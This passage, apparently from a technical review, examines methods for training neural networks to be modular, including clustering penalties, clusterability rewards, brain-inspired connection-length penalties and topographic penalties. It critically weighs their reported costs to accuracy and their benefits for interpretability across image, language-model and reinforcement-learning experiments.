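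*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner of their paper, describes the clustering steps. The algorithm starts from a matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the absolute weight between neurons $i$ and $j$. It sums the absolute weights of each neuron's connections to get $d_i$ and places these totals on the diagonal of a matrix $D$. Then it finds the eigenvectors of $D^{-1}(D - A)$ with the $k$ smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate per neuron, making each neuron a point in $k$ dimensions, and strongly connected neurons tend to lie close together. K-means, a standard method, then groups nearby points into clusters.

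The sum of those $k$ eigenvalues is never higher than the n-cut of any division into $k$ clusters. A penalty can therefore lower the sum without assigning any neuron to a cluster. For an eigenvalue $\mu$ with eigenvector $v$, scaled so that $\sum_i d_i v_i^2 = 1$, the effect of strengthening one connection is

$$\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial A_{ij}} = (v_i - v_j)^2 - \mu\,(v_i^2 + v_j^2)$$

This slope is positive when two neurons have very different coordinates, so training weakens the connection between them, and negative when their coordinates are similar, so training strengthens it. In the earlier example of a layer with four inputs, four outputs and cross weights $w$, the two smallest eigenvalues are 0 and $2w/(1+w)$, and their sum is exactly the n-cut.

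A penalty on the eigenvalues takes a lot of computation because it needs new eigenvectors of a matrix whenever the weights change. The 2020 networks took images of 28 by 28 pixels and had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, for a total of 1,818 neurons and about 400,000 connections. For these networks, the matrix is 1,818 by 1,818.

In Filan and colleagues' small networks trained to classify digits, a randomly chosen connection end had an 84% chance of leading out of its cluster without the regularizer and a 74% chance with it. Adding pruning to the regularizer lowered the chance to 46%, so the clusters were far from separate even in the most modular of these networks. The regularizer reduced accuracy only in the pruned networks, where it increased errors by 58%.

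Filan and colleagues also tried a clusterable initialization, in which training starts with larger weights within groups than between them. They conclude that their methods make fully connected networks more clusterable with "little reduction in accuracy". That description fits the unpruned digit networks better than the pruned ones. In their summary, they do not extend this claim to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image.

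Some of the same gain is available without a modularity penalty. Dropout, a common method against overfitting, switches off random neurons during training. One might expect it to spread connections more widely and so reduce modularity, but the 2020 experiments found the opposite. These are averages over 10 pruned networks per condition, with four clusters:

| Dataset | Test accuracy without dropout | With dropout | n-cut without dropout | With dropout |
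|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.4% | 97.9% | 2.00 | 1.84 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.3% | 86.9% | 1.88 | 1.73 |
| CIFAR-10, in grey | 41.5% | 42.2% | 2.06 | 1.84 |

Dropout lowered n-cut by 8 to 11%, and test accuracy changed by −2.4 to +0.7 points. The regularizer lowered n-cut by 11% in the unpruned digit networks. The comparison is loose because the networks and cluster counts differ, but a modularity penalty ought to do clearly better than dropout to justify its computation. The dropout networks also had lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies, whose n-cuts averaged 2.00 to 2.04. The unpruned networks trained with the regularizer did not have lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies.

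The 2020 experiments also tested whether training alone produces modularity. Networks trained on random images with random labels, which they could not learn, had an average n-cut of 2.09 after pruning, about the same as their shuffled copies. Networks that memorized a smaller random dataset reached 1.88, compared with 2.01 for their shuffled copies. So networks that learned became somewhat more modular, even when the labels were arbitrary. But the paper describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

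### Rewarding weight inside fixed clusters

In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) used a score that takes less computation. They trained a network normally for one epoch (one pass through the training data), then split a layer into four clusters with a version of spectral clustering. They trained for ten more epochs with a term that rewarded weight inside those clusters.

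The formula divided the sum of the weights inside clusters by the sum of all weights, without taking absolute values, so positive and negative weights could cancel. Suppose the weights inside clusters sum to 1, and the only weights between clusters are 5 and −5. All the weights then also sum to 1, so the score is 1, the value for complete separation, even though large weights connect the clusters.

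The 2025 paper squares each weight, which gives the clusterability $C$ and prevents this cancellation. It also drops the clustering algorithm. Golechha and colleagues divide the neurons into equal groups in the order in which they happen to be stored, usually four groups, and keep the groups fixed. They tried training normally for a while before adding the clusterability term, but this made no difference, so in most experiments the term is there from the start. Training minimizes

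$$L = L_{\text{CE}} - \lambda \sum_u C_u$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, the usual task loss for predicting a label or the next word, and $u$ runs over the weight matrices that the experimenter wants to separate. The minus sign means that training is rewarded for a higher $C$. This is equivalent to penalizing $1 - C$, the share of squared weight between clusters.

The derivative of $C$ shows what the term does to each weight. If $S$ is the sum of all squared weights in the matrix,

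$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial W_{ij}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{2W_{ij}}{S}(1 - C) & \text{inside a cluster} \\[2ex] -\dfrac{2W_{ij}}{S}\,C & \text{between clusters} \end{cases}$$

A gradient step on this term shrinks all cross weights by the same proportion and enlarges all inside weights by the same proportion. The two effects balance, so a small step leaves $S$ almost unchanged. Making every weight smaller does not improve the score, although it would with a plain penalty on the size of cross weights.

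Computing $C$ takes one pass through the matrix, or 4,096 entries for a layer that connects 64 neurons to 64 others. There are no eigenvectors to find. The disadvantage is the weak pressure on small cross weights. In the layer with four inputs and four outputs, these are the rates at which each score improves as $w$ falls:

| Cross weight $w$ | Rate of improvement in n-cut | Rate of improvement in $C$ |
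|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 1.96 | 0.02 |

An n-cut penalty is strongest when the modules are almost separate, while the reward for $C$ has nearly disappeared by then. Adam, the optimizer Golechha and colleagues use, can partly compensate for the weak reward. It divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so small cross weights may keep shrinking faster than the table suggests.

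Golechha and colleagues used a penalty strength of 40 for the results they discuss, though their table of settings for the small networks lists 20. Both values are strong. A ten-class network that guesses has a cross-entropy of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, while raising $C$ from its chance level of 0.25 to 1 with four clusters and $\lambda = 40$ lowers the total loss by 30. These experiments therefore avoid the problem with mild penalties, which seem to barely affect performance in almost any network. They report that their results were stable across various values of $\lambda$, but they did not trace the frontier between modularity and performance, which both papers leave for later work. In 2024, Golechha and colleagues expected the frontier "to be challenging" on harder tasks and larger models.

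### Modular addition and CIFAR-10

Modular addition is the clearest case of separating clusters without reducing task performance. In this task, the network must return the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 113. Golechha and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with one layer, a width of 128 and four attention heads, which move information between positions in the input. They report that it solved the task completely on both training and test data, while every component reached full clusterability. The result therefore does not depend on a few unpenalized layers carrying signals between clusters.

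The task may be unusually easy to divide, though. The network's internal representation of the numbers had nearly the same pattern of frequencies as in ordinary transformers trained on this task, and Golechha and colleagues infer that it learned the same algorithm. That algorithm represents the two numbers $a$ and $b$ as waves. For each possible answer $c$, it adds up terms of the form

$$\cos\bigl(\omega(a + b - c)\bigr)$$

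for a few frequencies $\omega$, each a multiple of $2\pi/113$. Every term is at its highest when $c$ is the correct answer. The calculation for one frequency does not need the result for another, and the network only has to add the terms at the end. If every module can read both numbers, each can handle some of the frequencies and never exchange anything with the others. A task that needs one module's result in the middle of another module's calculation would be a harder test.

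On CIFAR-10, the penalty did not apply to most of the network. The network has one convolutional layer, followed by a fully connected layer that maps 4,096 values to 64 neurons. This unpenalized layer has 262,144 weights, or 97% of the network's 271,424 parameters. The clustered layer comes after it and connects 64 neurons to another 64.

Golechha and colleagues count 1,024 parameters between clusters, or 0.4% of the network, but this seems to be the number inside clusters. Four clusters, each with 16 input and 16 output neurons, contain a total of $4 \times 16 \times 16 = 1{,}024$ weights, which leaves 3,072 between them, or 1.1% of the network. With either count, the experiment removes at most about 1% of the network's connections.

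Those connections are also easy to do without. Each of the 64 neurons that feed the clustered layer can use the whole image, so every module can get the features it needs. The output layer reads from all the modules and can combine their results. Neither of the obstacles from the previous section, missing inputs and functions that mix inputs across modules, is therefore severe here. The experiment shows that one small layer can be separated with little loss in performance when the layers around it can adapt, but it provides little evidence about separating the whole network.

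The papers also give little data on accuracy. The 2024 paper reports that the clustered network performed similarly to the original at a $C$ of 0.99, and the 2025 paper reports an accuracy above 95% on every label. Neither has a table comparing accuracy with and without the penalty. The 95% probably refers to training images, because networks with a single small convolutional layer usually do much worse on new CIFAR-10 images. If so, the penalty could still lower accuracy on new images by several points.

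### Fine-tuned language models

For language models, Golechha and colleagues mostly fine-tuned a trained model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP, a pair of weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix (the MLP input) reads from a list of 768 numbers shared by all the layers, and the second (the MLP output) writes its result back to that list.

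They first fine-tuned on Wikipedia text with the penalty on one of these matrices at a time, to find each matrix's maximum clusterability, the highest $C$ it reaches before performance degrades. In every layer except the first, the input matrix reached a higher maximum than the output matrix. So the effect of separation on performance depends on where in a model the penalty applies, and using the same target for $C$ in every matrix would probably lose some performance that more careful targets could preserve.

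Each run penalizes one matrix and lets all the others compensate, so these maxima do not add up to a maximum for the whole model. If all 24 matrices have to reach their maxima at once, they can no longer compensate for one another, and losses too small to notice in one matrix can accumulate.

Golechha and colleagues also penalized all 12 input matrices together. These hold about 28 million of the model's 124 million parameters, a far larger share than in the CIFAR-10 network. With four clusters, each MLP neuron then reads mainly from 192 of the 768 shared numbers. But the attention heads and the MLP output matrices can still write to any of the 768, so information from one cluster can reach another a layer later.

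Fine-tuning makes it harder to tell how much the penalty hurts performance. Further training on Wikipedia makes a model better at predicting Wikipedia, which can offset the harm from separating the clusters. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned a second model for equally long without the penalty and compared how the two models' modules behave. But even equal losses on Wikipedia would not show whether the modular model had become worse at other kinds of text, which the original model learned from much broader data. A model trained with the penalty from the start could also do better or worse than a fine-tuned one, because it would never have built connections that the penalty later removes.

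The results for Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, show how high $C$ can go after two epochs of fine-tuning. The last column is an estimate of the share of absolute weight that still crosses between clusters. The estimate assumes that the weights inside and between clusters differ in typical size but have distributions of the same shape.

| Clusters | $C$ by chance | $C$ before fine-tuning | $C$ after | Estimated share of weight that still crosses |
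|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 | 28% |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 | 39% |

With eight clusters, there are seven cross weights for every inside weight. At a $C$ of 0.946, a typical cross weight is about 9% as large as a typical inside weight, so seven cross weights add up to 63% of one inside weight. More than a third of the total weight may therefore still run between modules, even though the score looks close to complete separation. The table also lists no loss or accuracy, so it shows that a high $C$ is reachable but not how reaching it affects task performance.

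Gemma, a Google model that Golechha and colleagues used in a version with about 1 billion parameters, is the exception to the pattern of no visible loss. When they fine-tuned it on chemistry questions with four clusters, the modular model did worse than the ordinary one. Gemma is the largest model in the paper, and the result fits the 2024 expectation that larger models and harder tasks would worsen the trade-off. One model on one subject cannot show whether size or subject was responsible, but it is enough to reject a general claim that the penalty never reduces performance.

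### Smaller circuits without more specialized modules

Golechha and colleagues wanted modules so that they could study the parts of a network one at a time. To test whether the penalty helped, they measured the size of the circuit for each label, which is the set of connections left after a program repeatedly deleted connections for as long as performance on that label held up. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the modular network, ranging from 33% to 90% across the ten labels. On MNIST, the average of their ten figures is 38%, ranging from 8% to 68%.

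Part of this reduction may follow directly from the penalty. The CIFAR-10 circuits each contain at most about 1% of the network, or 2,700 parameters, and the penalty has already pushed 3,072 weights close to zero, so a circuit in the modular network has fewer useful connections available in that layer. Smaller circuits make a mechanism easier to find, whatever their cause. But circuit size does not measure functional separation, because two small circuits can lie in the same module and one small circuit can spread over all four.

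The conclusion about specialization changed between versions. The 2024 paper reported that its clusters learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits". The February 2025 version, *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, still reported that modules specialized, and gave examples from CIFAR-10. One cluster was sufficient and necessary for recognizing deer. Another recognized ships and helped recognize airplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front.

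But any quarter of a network's neurons is likely to matter more for some classes than for others. The third version, from July 2025, kept the finding about smaller circuits but not the one about specialization, and had a more neutral title, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. Golechha and colleagues withdrew the 2024 preprint a day after that version appeared, perhaps only because the newer paper had replaced it.

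The GPT-2 results show how easily one can mistake something else for specialization. Golechha and colleagues took examples that the intact model got right, ran the model with each of its four modules switched on alone, and counted how many of the four failed. All four failed on about 30% of examples in the ordinary model, but on only about 1% in the modular model. The modular model had many more examples on which just one module failed.

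The main text of the February version took this to mean that the modular model needs only one or two modules for most examples. But if only one module fails, the other three each succeed alone, as the paper's appendix explains. Those three modules may be copies or near-copies of one another, at least for that job, or the attention heads, which stayed on throughout, may handle these examples with little help from any module. Either way, deleting one module to remove an ability would probably leave that ability in place.

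The clusterability term does not favour specialized modules over redundant ones, because it depends only on the weights and the cluster boundaries, not on labels or tasks. Four modules can score a $C$ of 1 whether each recognizes all ten classes or they divide the classes among themselves. The task loss encourages specialization only weakly when every module can see the whole input, as in the CIFAR-10 network. Casper, Hod and colleagues also measure clusterability and specialization as separate properties in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*.

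Béna and Goodman did find specialization in their two-digit experiment at a $C$ of around 0.99, the level that the CIFAR-10 network reached. But in that experiment, cutting the cross-connections left each subnetwork with only its own digit to rely on. In the CIFAR-10 network, cutting them removes almost no information, which helps explain both why performance drops so little and why the modules do not specialize.

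## Penalties on connection length

Unlike a penalty on connections between clusters, a penalty on connection length doesn't require the experimenter to decide which neurons belong together. The experimenter gives every neuron a position in space and penalizes long connections more than short ones. Neurons that depend on one another then tend to end up close together, and weights between distant neurons tend to disappear.

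Brains have a similar constraint, because longer nerve fibres use more energy and space and delay the signal. In 1992, Jacobs and Jordan penalized weights in proportion to their length in small, fully connected networks. *Improved robustness and functional localization in topographic CNNs through weight similarity* (Truong and Hasson, 2025) reports that neighbouring units in Jacobs and Jordan's networks came to respond to similar inputs and that the networks became sparser. In 2013, Clune, Mouret and Lipson used an evolutionary algorithm on tiny networks to study whether connection cost could have led to modularity in living things. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, combined connection cost with gradient descent to make networks easier to interpret, a method they call brain-inspired modular training (BIMT).

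### How the penalty works

In BIMT, each layer of neurons forms a row. The neurons in a row are evenly spaced over a width $A$, and neighbouring rows are a distance $y_*$ apart. A connection from a neuron at horizontal position $x_j$ to one at $x_k$ in the next row has length

$$d_{jk} = |x_j - x_k| + y_*$$

The connection cost multiplies each weight's magnitude by this length and adds up the results over all layers:

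$$P = \sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_{j,k} d_{jk}\,|W_{jk}|$$

Training minimizes the task loss plus $\lambda P$. The penalty also includes the biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs, each with length $y_*$. If $A = 0$, every connection has the same length, and the method becomes L1 regularization, which penalizes weights by absolute value alone.

In their first experiments, Liu and colleagues set $A = 2$ and $y_* = 0.1$. Lengths range from 0.1 for a connection straight to the next row to almost 2.1 for one between opposite ends, so the penalty on the same weight can be about 21 times as large depending on its position.

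In the one-weight network from earlier, an absolute penalty gave a weight of $s - \lambda$, where $s$ is the ideal weight. Multiplying the penalty by the connection's length $d$ changes the weight to $s - \lambda d$, and the excess loss is $\frac{1}{2}\lambda^2 d^2$ until the weight reaches zero. For $s = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, a connection of length 0.1 has a weight of 0.48 and adds 0.0002 to the loss. A connection of length 2.1 has a weight of 0.08 and adds 0.088, even though it is just as useful for the task. The task loss therefore depends on whether the important connections are short.

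### Why neurons swap places

Gradient descent changes weights gradually, which can leave neurons in the wrong places. Suppose a network has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, two hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs. The first neurons of each layer are aligned vertically, and the second neurons are one unit to their right. The first output should be $\text{ReLU}(a)$ and the second $\text{ReLU}(b)$. By chance, the network has learned to process $a$ in the second hidden neuron and $b$ in the first. It uses four connections, each with a weight of 1, and all of them cross from one side to the other. With $y_* = 0.1$, each has length 1.1, so the connection cost is 4.4. If each hidden neuron processed the input on its own side, the cost would be 0.4.

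To reach the straight arrangement, gradient descent would have to change the first hidden neuron gradually from detecting $b$ to detecting $a$, and the second from detecting $a$ to detecting $b$. Partway through, both neurons would respond to mixtures of $a$ and $b$, and the outputs would be wrong. With only two hidden neurons, the crossed and straight arrangements are the only ones without error, apart from rescaling, so every gradual route between them raises the task loss. If $\lambda$ is small, the reduction in the connection penalty cannot offset this rise, and gradient descent keeps the crossed arrangement.

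BIMT avoids the problem by swapping the two hidden neurons, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights. This reduces the penalty from 4.4 to 0.4 in one step without changing the function the network computes.

Every 200 training steps, Liu and colleagues pick the neurons in each layer with the largest total weight on their connections. They swap each one with whichever neuron in its layer gives the largest reduction in connection cost, if any swap reduces it. Trying every order of the neurons would be impractical even in small layers, since 20 neurons have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders. They also allow inputs and outputs to swap, except where their positions matter, as with the pixels of an image. A length penalty seems to need some such help to produce modularity, since Béna and Goodman note that two earlier studies of networks whose neurons have positions in space both needed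 an additional regularization or optimization technique before modularity emerged.

### Results on small tasks

Liu and colleagues tested BIMT on eight small problems, three of which were formulas. In the first formula, two outputs depend on separate pairs of inputs. In the second, three outputs share the squares of the inputs. The third gives the distance between two points, which requires the squared distance as an intermediate result. The other problems include two-moon classification, which separates two crescents of points, and in-context regression, where a small transformer has to infer a multiplier from one example.

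| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Formulas with shared squares | loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Distance formula | loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| In-context regression | loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Two-moon classification | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Modular addition | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Combining permutations of four objects | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
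| MNIST | accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Liu and colleagues describe the drop in performance as absent or modest. Some of the losses rise a lot in relative terms, but they start very small. For the distance formula, the error grows by a factor of 11, from about 0.05% to 0.5% of the distance's variance over the inputs used, which is about 0.25. On MNIST, the network makes a third more errors. The three tasks with 100% accuracy are too easy to show a small drop in performance, because a network can lose some of its margin and still get every answer right.

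The two independent formulas are a useful check because neither uses the other's inputs, so the ideal weights between the two halves are zero and separating them should not raise the loss. BIMT split the network into two separate modules, but the loss still rose by 28%. This is probably because every weight has a length of at least $y_*$, so the penalty also shrinks useful weights inside the modules and removes neurons that would improve the fit. A frontier traced with this penalty therefore combines the effect of separation with that of fewer and smaller weights.

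Liu and colleagues partly allow for this by changing the penalty strength during training. For the formulas, $\lambda$ is 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 again for the last 5,000. The weaker penalty at the end lets the remaining weights recover some of their size.

They also compared the parts of BIMT on a network with two outputs, $x_1x_4 + x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_4 - x_2x_3$. The natural solution computes each product in its own module and combines the two only at the end. L1 alone made the network fairly sparse but not modular. Adding either the distance penalty or swapping made it reasonably readable. With both, the network split into two parallel modules. Its test loss was slightly higher than after ordinary training but lower than with L1 alone, perhaps because BIMT shrinks useful weights less once their connections are short, whereas L1 ignores connection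 length.

To test how far each network could be pruned, Liu and colleagues then deleted its smallest weights and biases, raising the threshold step by step. BIMT and L1 with distance gave the lowest loss for a given number of remaining parameters, ahead of L1 alone. These results show how loss changes with pruning, but not how it changes with modularity. In the journal version, they average their results over five random starts and add a measure of modularity from Newman's method, which identifies groups with more connection weight inside them than expected by chance. By this measure, BIMT produced more modular networks than L1 or no penalty on every test problem.

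Chance has a large effect on which modules appear. When Liu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of only $10^{-6}$ to the starting weights of a modular addition network, the modules stayed mostly in place, but their connections to the output changed considerably. Different random starts produced different numbers of modules. Five runs may be enough to estimate an average loss, but that average combines networks with different layouts.

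In the main network trained on addition modulo 59, BIMT produced three modules. Removing one reduced accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. These large drops fit better with the earlier account of modular addition, in which the network needs the sum of the waves from all its modules, than with Liu and colleagues' comparison to majority voting. If three voters normally agreed on the right answer, the other two would still win after one was removed. The modules are separate in structure but all work on the same task, so deleting one would not selectively remove a particular ability.

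### Finding circuits

Smaller circuits are one benefit that might justify a higher loss. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained one MNIST network for each combination of L1, distance and swapping, and one with no penalty. Nainani then used an automated search to look for the neurons that detect circles, using pairs of images such as an 8 and a 3, and for those that detect straight lines. In the table, a lower output difference means the circuit more closely reproduces the full network's output.

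| Training | Circles: output difference | Circles: connections kept | Lines: output difference | Lines: connections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 13.7% | 7.12 | 13.7% |
| L1 | 2.34 | 4.5% | 1.38 | 4.4% |
| L1 and swapping | 1.95 | 3.7% | 1.69 | 4.2% |
| L1 and distance | 1.80 | 1.8% | 1.47 | 1.9% |
| BIMT (all three) | 1.27 | 1.4% | 1.33 | 1.6% |

BIMT circuits kept about a tenth as many connections as those in the unpenalized network and a third as many as those in the L1 network. The differences in output are harder to interpret because Nainani's confidence intervals come from resampling images and do not include the variation between training runs.

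Comparing the rows for L1 with and without swapping gives a rough idea of that variation. Plain L1 ignores positions, and swapping does not change what a network computes, so adding swaps to L1 should matter little, apart from optimizer details. But the output difference changed by 0.39 for circles and 0.31 for lines. BIMT's advantage over L1 is well above this for circles, at 1.07, but only 0.05 for lines. The measure also depends on the scale of a network's outputs, so a network with smaller outputs can score better even if its circuit is no more faithful.

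Nainani concludes that BIMT makes the search significantly more efficient. For circles, the search took 93.8 seconds with BIMT and 95.4 seconds without a penalty. For lines, it took 84.5 seconds with BIMT and 86.5 without, so the saving was about 2% in both cases. Training methods with swaps needed almost 1.5 times as much memory as the others and much more time. The circuit for circles distinguished 3s from 8s with 97.0% accuracy in the BIMT network and 96.1% in the L1 network, but these results are weak evidence of how well either network classifies all ten digits.

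### Twenty cognitive tasks

A stronger case for modularity at no extra loss comes from recurrent networks. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, trained networks on 20 tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and primates. The tasks draw on a common set of subtasks, so neurons that specialize in one subtask can serve several tasks. The 400 hidden neurons lie on a grid of 20 by 20, and the penalty is

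$$P = \|W\|_1 + A\,\|D \odot W\|_1 + \text{the absolute input and output weights and biases}$$

Here $\|W\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights between hidden neurons, and $D \odot W$ multiplies each of these weights by its length.

Networks trained on such tasks already have functional modules, which are groups of neurons active in the same tasks. The experimenters also wanted anatomical modularity, where the neurons in each group sit close together. They counted neurons that had no member of their own group among their eight neighbours, measured how far each group spread, and compared both results with those from 10,000 random rearrangements of the important neurons. Only the BIMT network differed clearly from its rearranged copies. The networks trained with L1 or without regularization did not, although Shi and colleagues found that L1 can sharpen functional modules.

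On the grid, BIMT had lower error than L1 at the same number of active neurons or the same total wiring length. This advantage disappeared when the neurons were on a line, and the two methods had similar frontiers on a harder set of 84 tasks. In the line experiment, the network without a penalty did not have the lowest error, so some regularization seems to have helped. The paper concludes that networks can gain anatomical modularity without losing accuracy or sparsity.

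This is plausible partly because anatomical modularity can come from relabelling: swapping neurons can gather a functional group in one part of the grid without changing the error. The distance term was also mild. With $A = 1$, the penalty is 1.05 times the size of a weight between adjacent neurons and 2.9 times the size of one between opposite corners. This range is much smaller than in the formula experiments and makes the penalty fairly close to plain L1, which may explain the similar frontiers.

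The modules were also connected to each other. Connection strength fell quickly with distance but peaked again at about 0.6, which the paper attributes to connections between modules. The network shown in detail, trained at $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, used only about 100 of its 400 neurons. The frontiers plot error against sparsity, so they do not show at what penalty strength accuracy breaks down or how modular the network is by then.

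### Agents that learn from reward

A larger loss in performance appeared in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards which actions to take. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained agents to move through small grids. In one task, the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys. In another, it had to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. A third task extended the obstacle task to three dimensions by adding forward and backward moves. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so an agent's average return is also its success rate.

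The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the penalty on them was

$$P = \sum \log\bigl((d_{ij} - d_s)\,|W_{ij}| + 1\bigr)$$

where $d_s$ reduces all lengths by a fixed amount. With L1, two weights of 1 cost the same as one weight of 2 over the same distance. With the logarithm and an adjusted length of 1, the two weights cost 1.39 and the single one 1.10, so training favours fewer, stronger connections. Soligo and colleagues found that this gave a better combination of return and separation than L1.

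They trained each network normally at first and then raised $\lambda$ gradually. Later they deleted weights smaller than 1% of the largest in each layer and continued training without the penalty. The last stage lets the remaining weights return to useful sizes, so the final return depends less on shrinkage than in BIMT. Even so, performance fell in all three tasks by the time modules emerged:

| Task | $\lambda$ when modules emerge | Fall in return | Parameters removed |
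|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the correct key | about 0.02 | 0.8% | 89% |
| Avoid moving obstacles | about 0.02 | 11.4% | 90.5% |
| Avoid obstacles in three dimensions | about 0.04 | 12.5% | 96.5% |

The averages come from 10 runs. Each module that emerged controlled movement along one axis, which may explain why the loss in performance differs so much. To reach a key, an agent can compare horizontal positions to decide on horizontal moves and vertical positions to decide on vertical ones. Both modules also need the input that identifies the correct key, and that input stayed connected to both at every penalty strength. But an obstacle only blocks a horizontal move if it is in the same row, so avoiding it requires combining horizontal and vertical information, which a network with separated modules cannot do.

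The changes in the obstacle-task networks fit this explanation. As $\lambda$ rose, their modules became fully independent, and the networks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles. At still higher values they used only the goal, until at some threshold both return and sparsity collapsed. Part of the fall in return may also come from deleting about 90% of the parameters, and the experiment does not include an equally sparse network without modules for comparison at the same point.

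These agents also provide better evidence of functional separation than most networks trained for modularity. Soligo and colleagues disabled one module at a time by setting its parameters to −50. This reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in one network and up and down moves by 95% in another. The effect was less even in a network with a weaker penalty, where disabling one module cut vertical moves by 91% but disabling the other cut horizontal moves by only 42%. In the obstacle tasks, disabling a module lowered the success rate without raising the proportion of actions that ended in failure, so the remaining modules could still make sensible decisions.

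### Short connections without modules

Connection cost is only a stand-in for separation, because a network can have short connections throughout and no boundaries between groups. Suppose each of 100 neurons in a row connects, with equal weight, to every neuron within five places of its own position in the next row of 100. If we split both rows in the middle, only 30 of the 1,070 connections cross the split, so $C$ is 0.97.

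Moving the split ten places to either side gives the same result, so the network has no natural modules. A signal can travel five places in each layer, and after ten such layers a neuron in the middle can depend on every input. Newman's score is still high, at about 0.69 for five groups of 20 neurons, compared with 0.80 for five completely separate groups. BIMT's high scores could therefore partly reflect short connections, although that would not explain the fully separate modules for the independent formulas.

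Soligo and colleagues tested for this kind of mismatch by comparing modules found from the weights with groups of neurons whose activity rises and falls together. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and around 0 for unrelated ones. With $d_s = 1$, connections straight to the next layer incurred no penalty, and the modules were highly isolated, but the index never exceeded 0.3. They chose $d_s = 0.95$, which gave better agreement while keeping isolation high.

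In ablation tests, distance weighting improved both isolation and agreement, while swapping improved only isolation. The benefit to isolation shrank as the penalty became stronger, probably because a very sparse network has separate pathways wherever its neurons are. Much of the separation that people attribute to distance may therefore come from sparsity when the penalty is strong.

A length penalty also cannot create modules that a task does not require. Soligo and colleagues got one sparse module in the video game Pong, where the player moves a paddle along a single axis. Every agent trained at $\lambda = 0.045$ reached the perfect average score of 21, and 37 parameters were enough to do so. Above 0.05, results varied between random starts, and some agents performed much worse. A frontier of score against connection cost would look almost flat up to that point, even though the network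 had not separated into modules.

Another way to make connections local is to leave the overall size of the weights out of the distance term. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* describes recurrent networks whose 100 neurons correspond to regions of the left half of the human brain. The penalty on their recurrent weights is

$$P = 1 - r(W, S) + \frac{\|W\|^2}{n}$$

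where $S$ is high for nearby regions, $r$ is the correlation between weights and proximity, and $n$ is the number of neurons. Making all the weights smaller leaves $r$ unchanged, so only the separate last term rewards small weights. But if the weights keep their signs, a strong negative weight between distant neurons can raise the correlation more than a weight of zero. The networks could then match the geometry of the brain while distant regions continue to influence each other strongly.

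### Making neighbours alike

Topographic penalties also place neurons in space, but they make neighbouring neurons similar instead of making connections short. Researchers usually use them to imitate the smooth maps in the brain's visual areas, where nearby cells respond to similar things. These penalties can also group related functions together, and researchers have measured accuracy at several penalty strengths.

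Truong and Hasson compared two versions of the penalty on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In both, one layer of 121 units forms an 11 by 11 grid, and the penalty applies to immediate neighbours. The first, weight similarity, penalizes the distance between the neighbours' lists of incoming weights. The second, activation similarity, penalizes $1 - r$, where $r$ is the correlation between their activations. They trained 10 networks at each of six penalty strengths from 0.1 to 3, and 10 control networks without the penalty.

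On MNIST, the control networks reached about 97% accuracy. The networks with weight similarity were slightly more accurate than the controls at a penalty strength of 0.1, but stronger penalties lowered accuracy by up to about 2 points. There was no such gain on CIFAR-10, where the controls scored 78%, the networks with activation similarity between 77% and 78%, and those with weight similarity between 74% and 77%. A weak penalty can therefore improve accuracy on new images, as regularization often does, but a small gain on one easy dataset does not show that it generally will.

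The cost of a strong penalty has a different cause from the cost of separation. If weight similarity went all the way, every unit in the grid would have the same incoming weights, and 121 units would compute only one feature. Truong and Hasson measured how close the networks came to this with effective dimensionality:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \mu_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \mu_i^2}$$

The eigenvalues $\mu_i$ describe how much the layer varies in different directions. The measure is 121 if the layer varies equally in all directions, and 1 if it varies in only one. It fell as the penalty grew stronger, faster for weight similarity than for activation similarity. At a strength of 0.1, however, it was higher than in the controls, which may help explain the slight gain on MNIST. These changes do not require weaker connections between distant groups, and the next layer still receives input from all 121 units.

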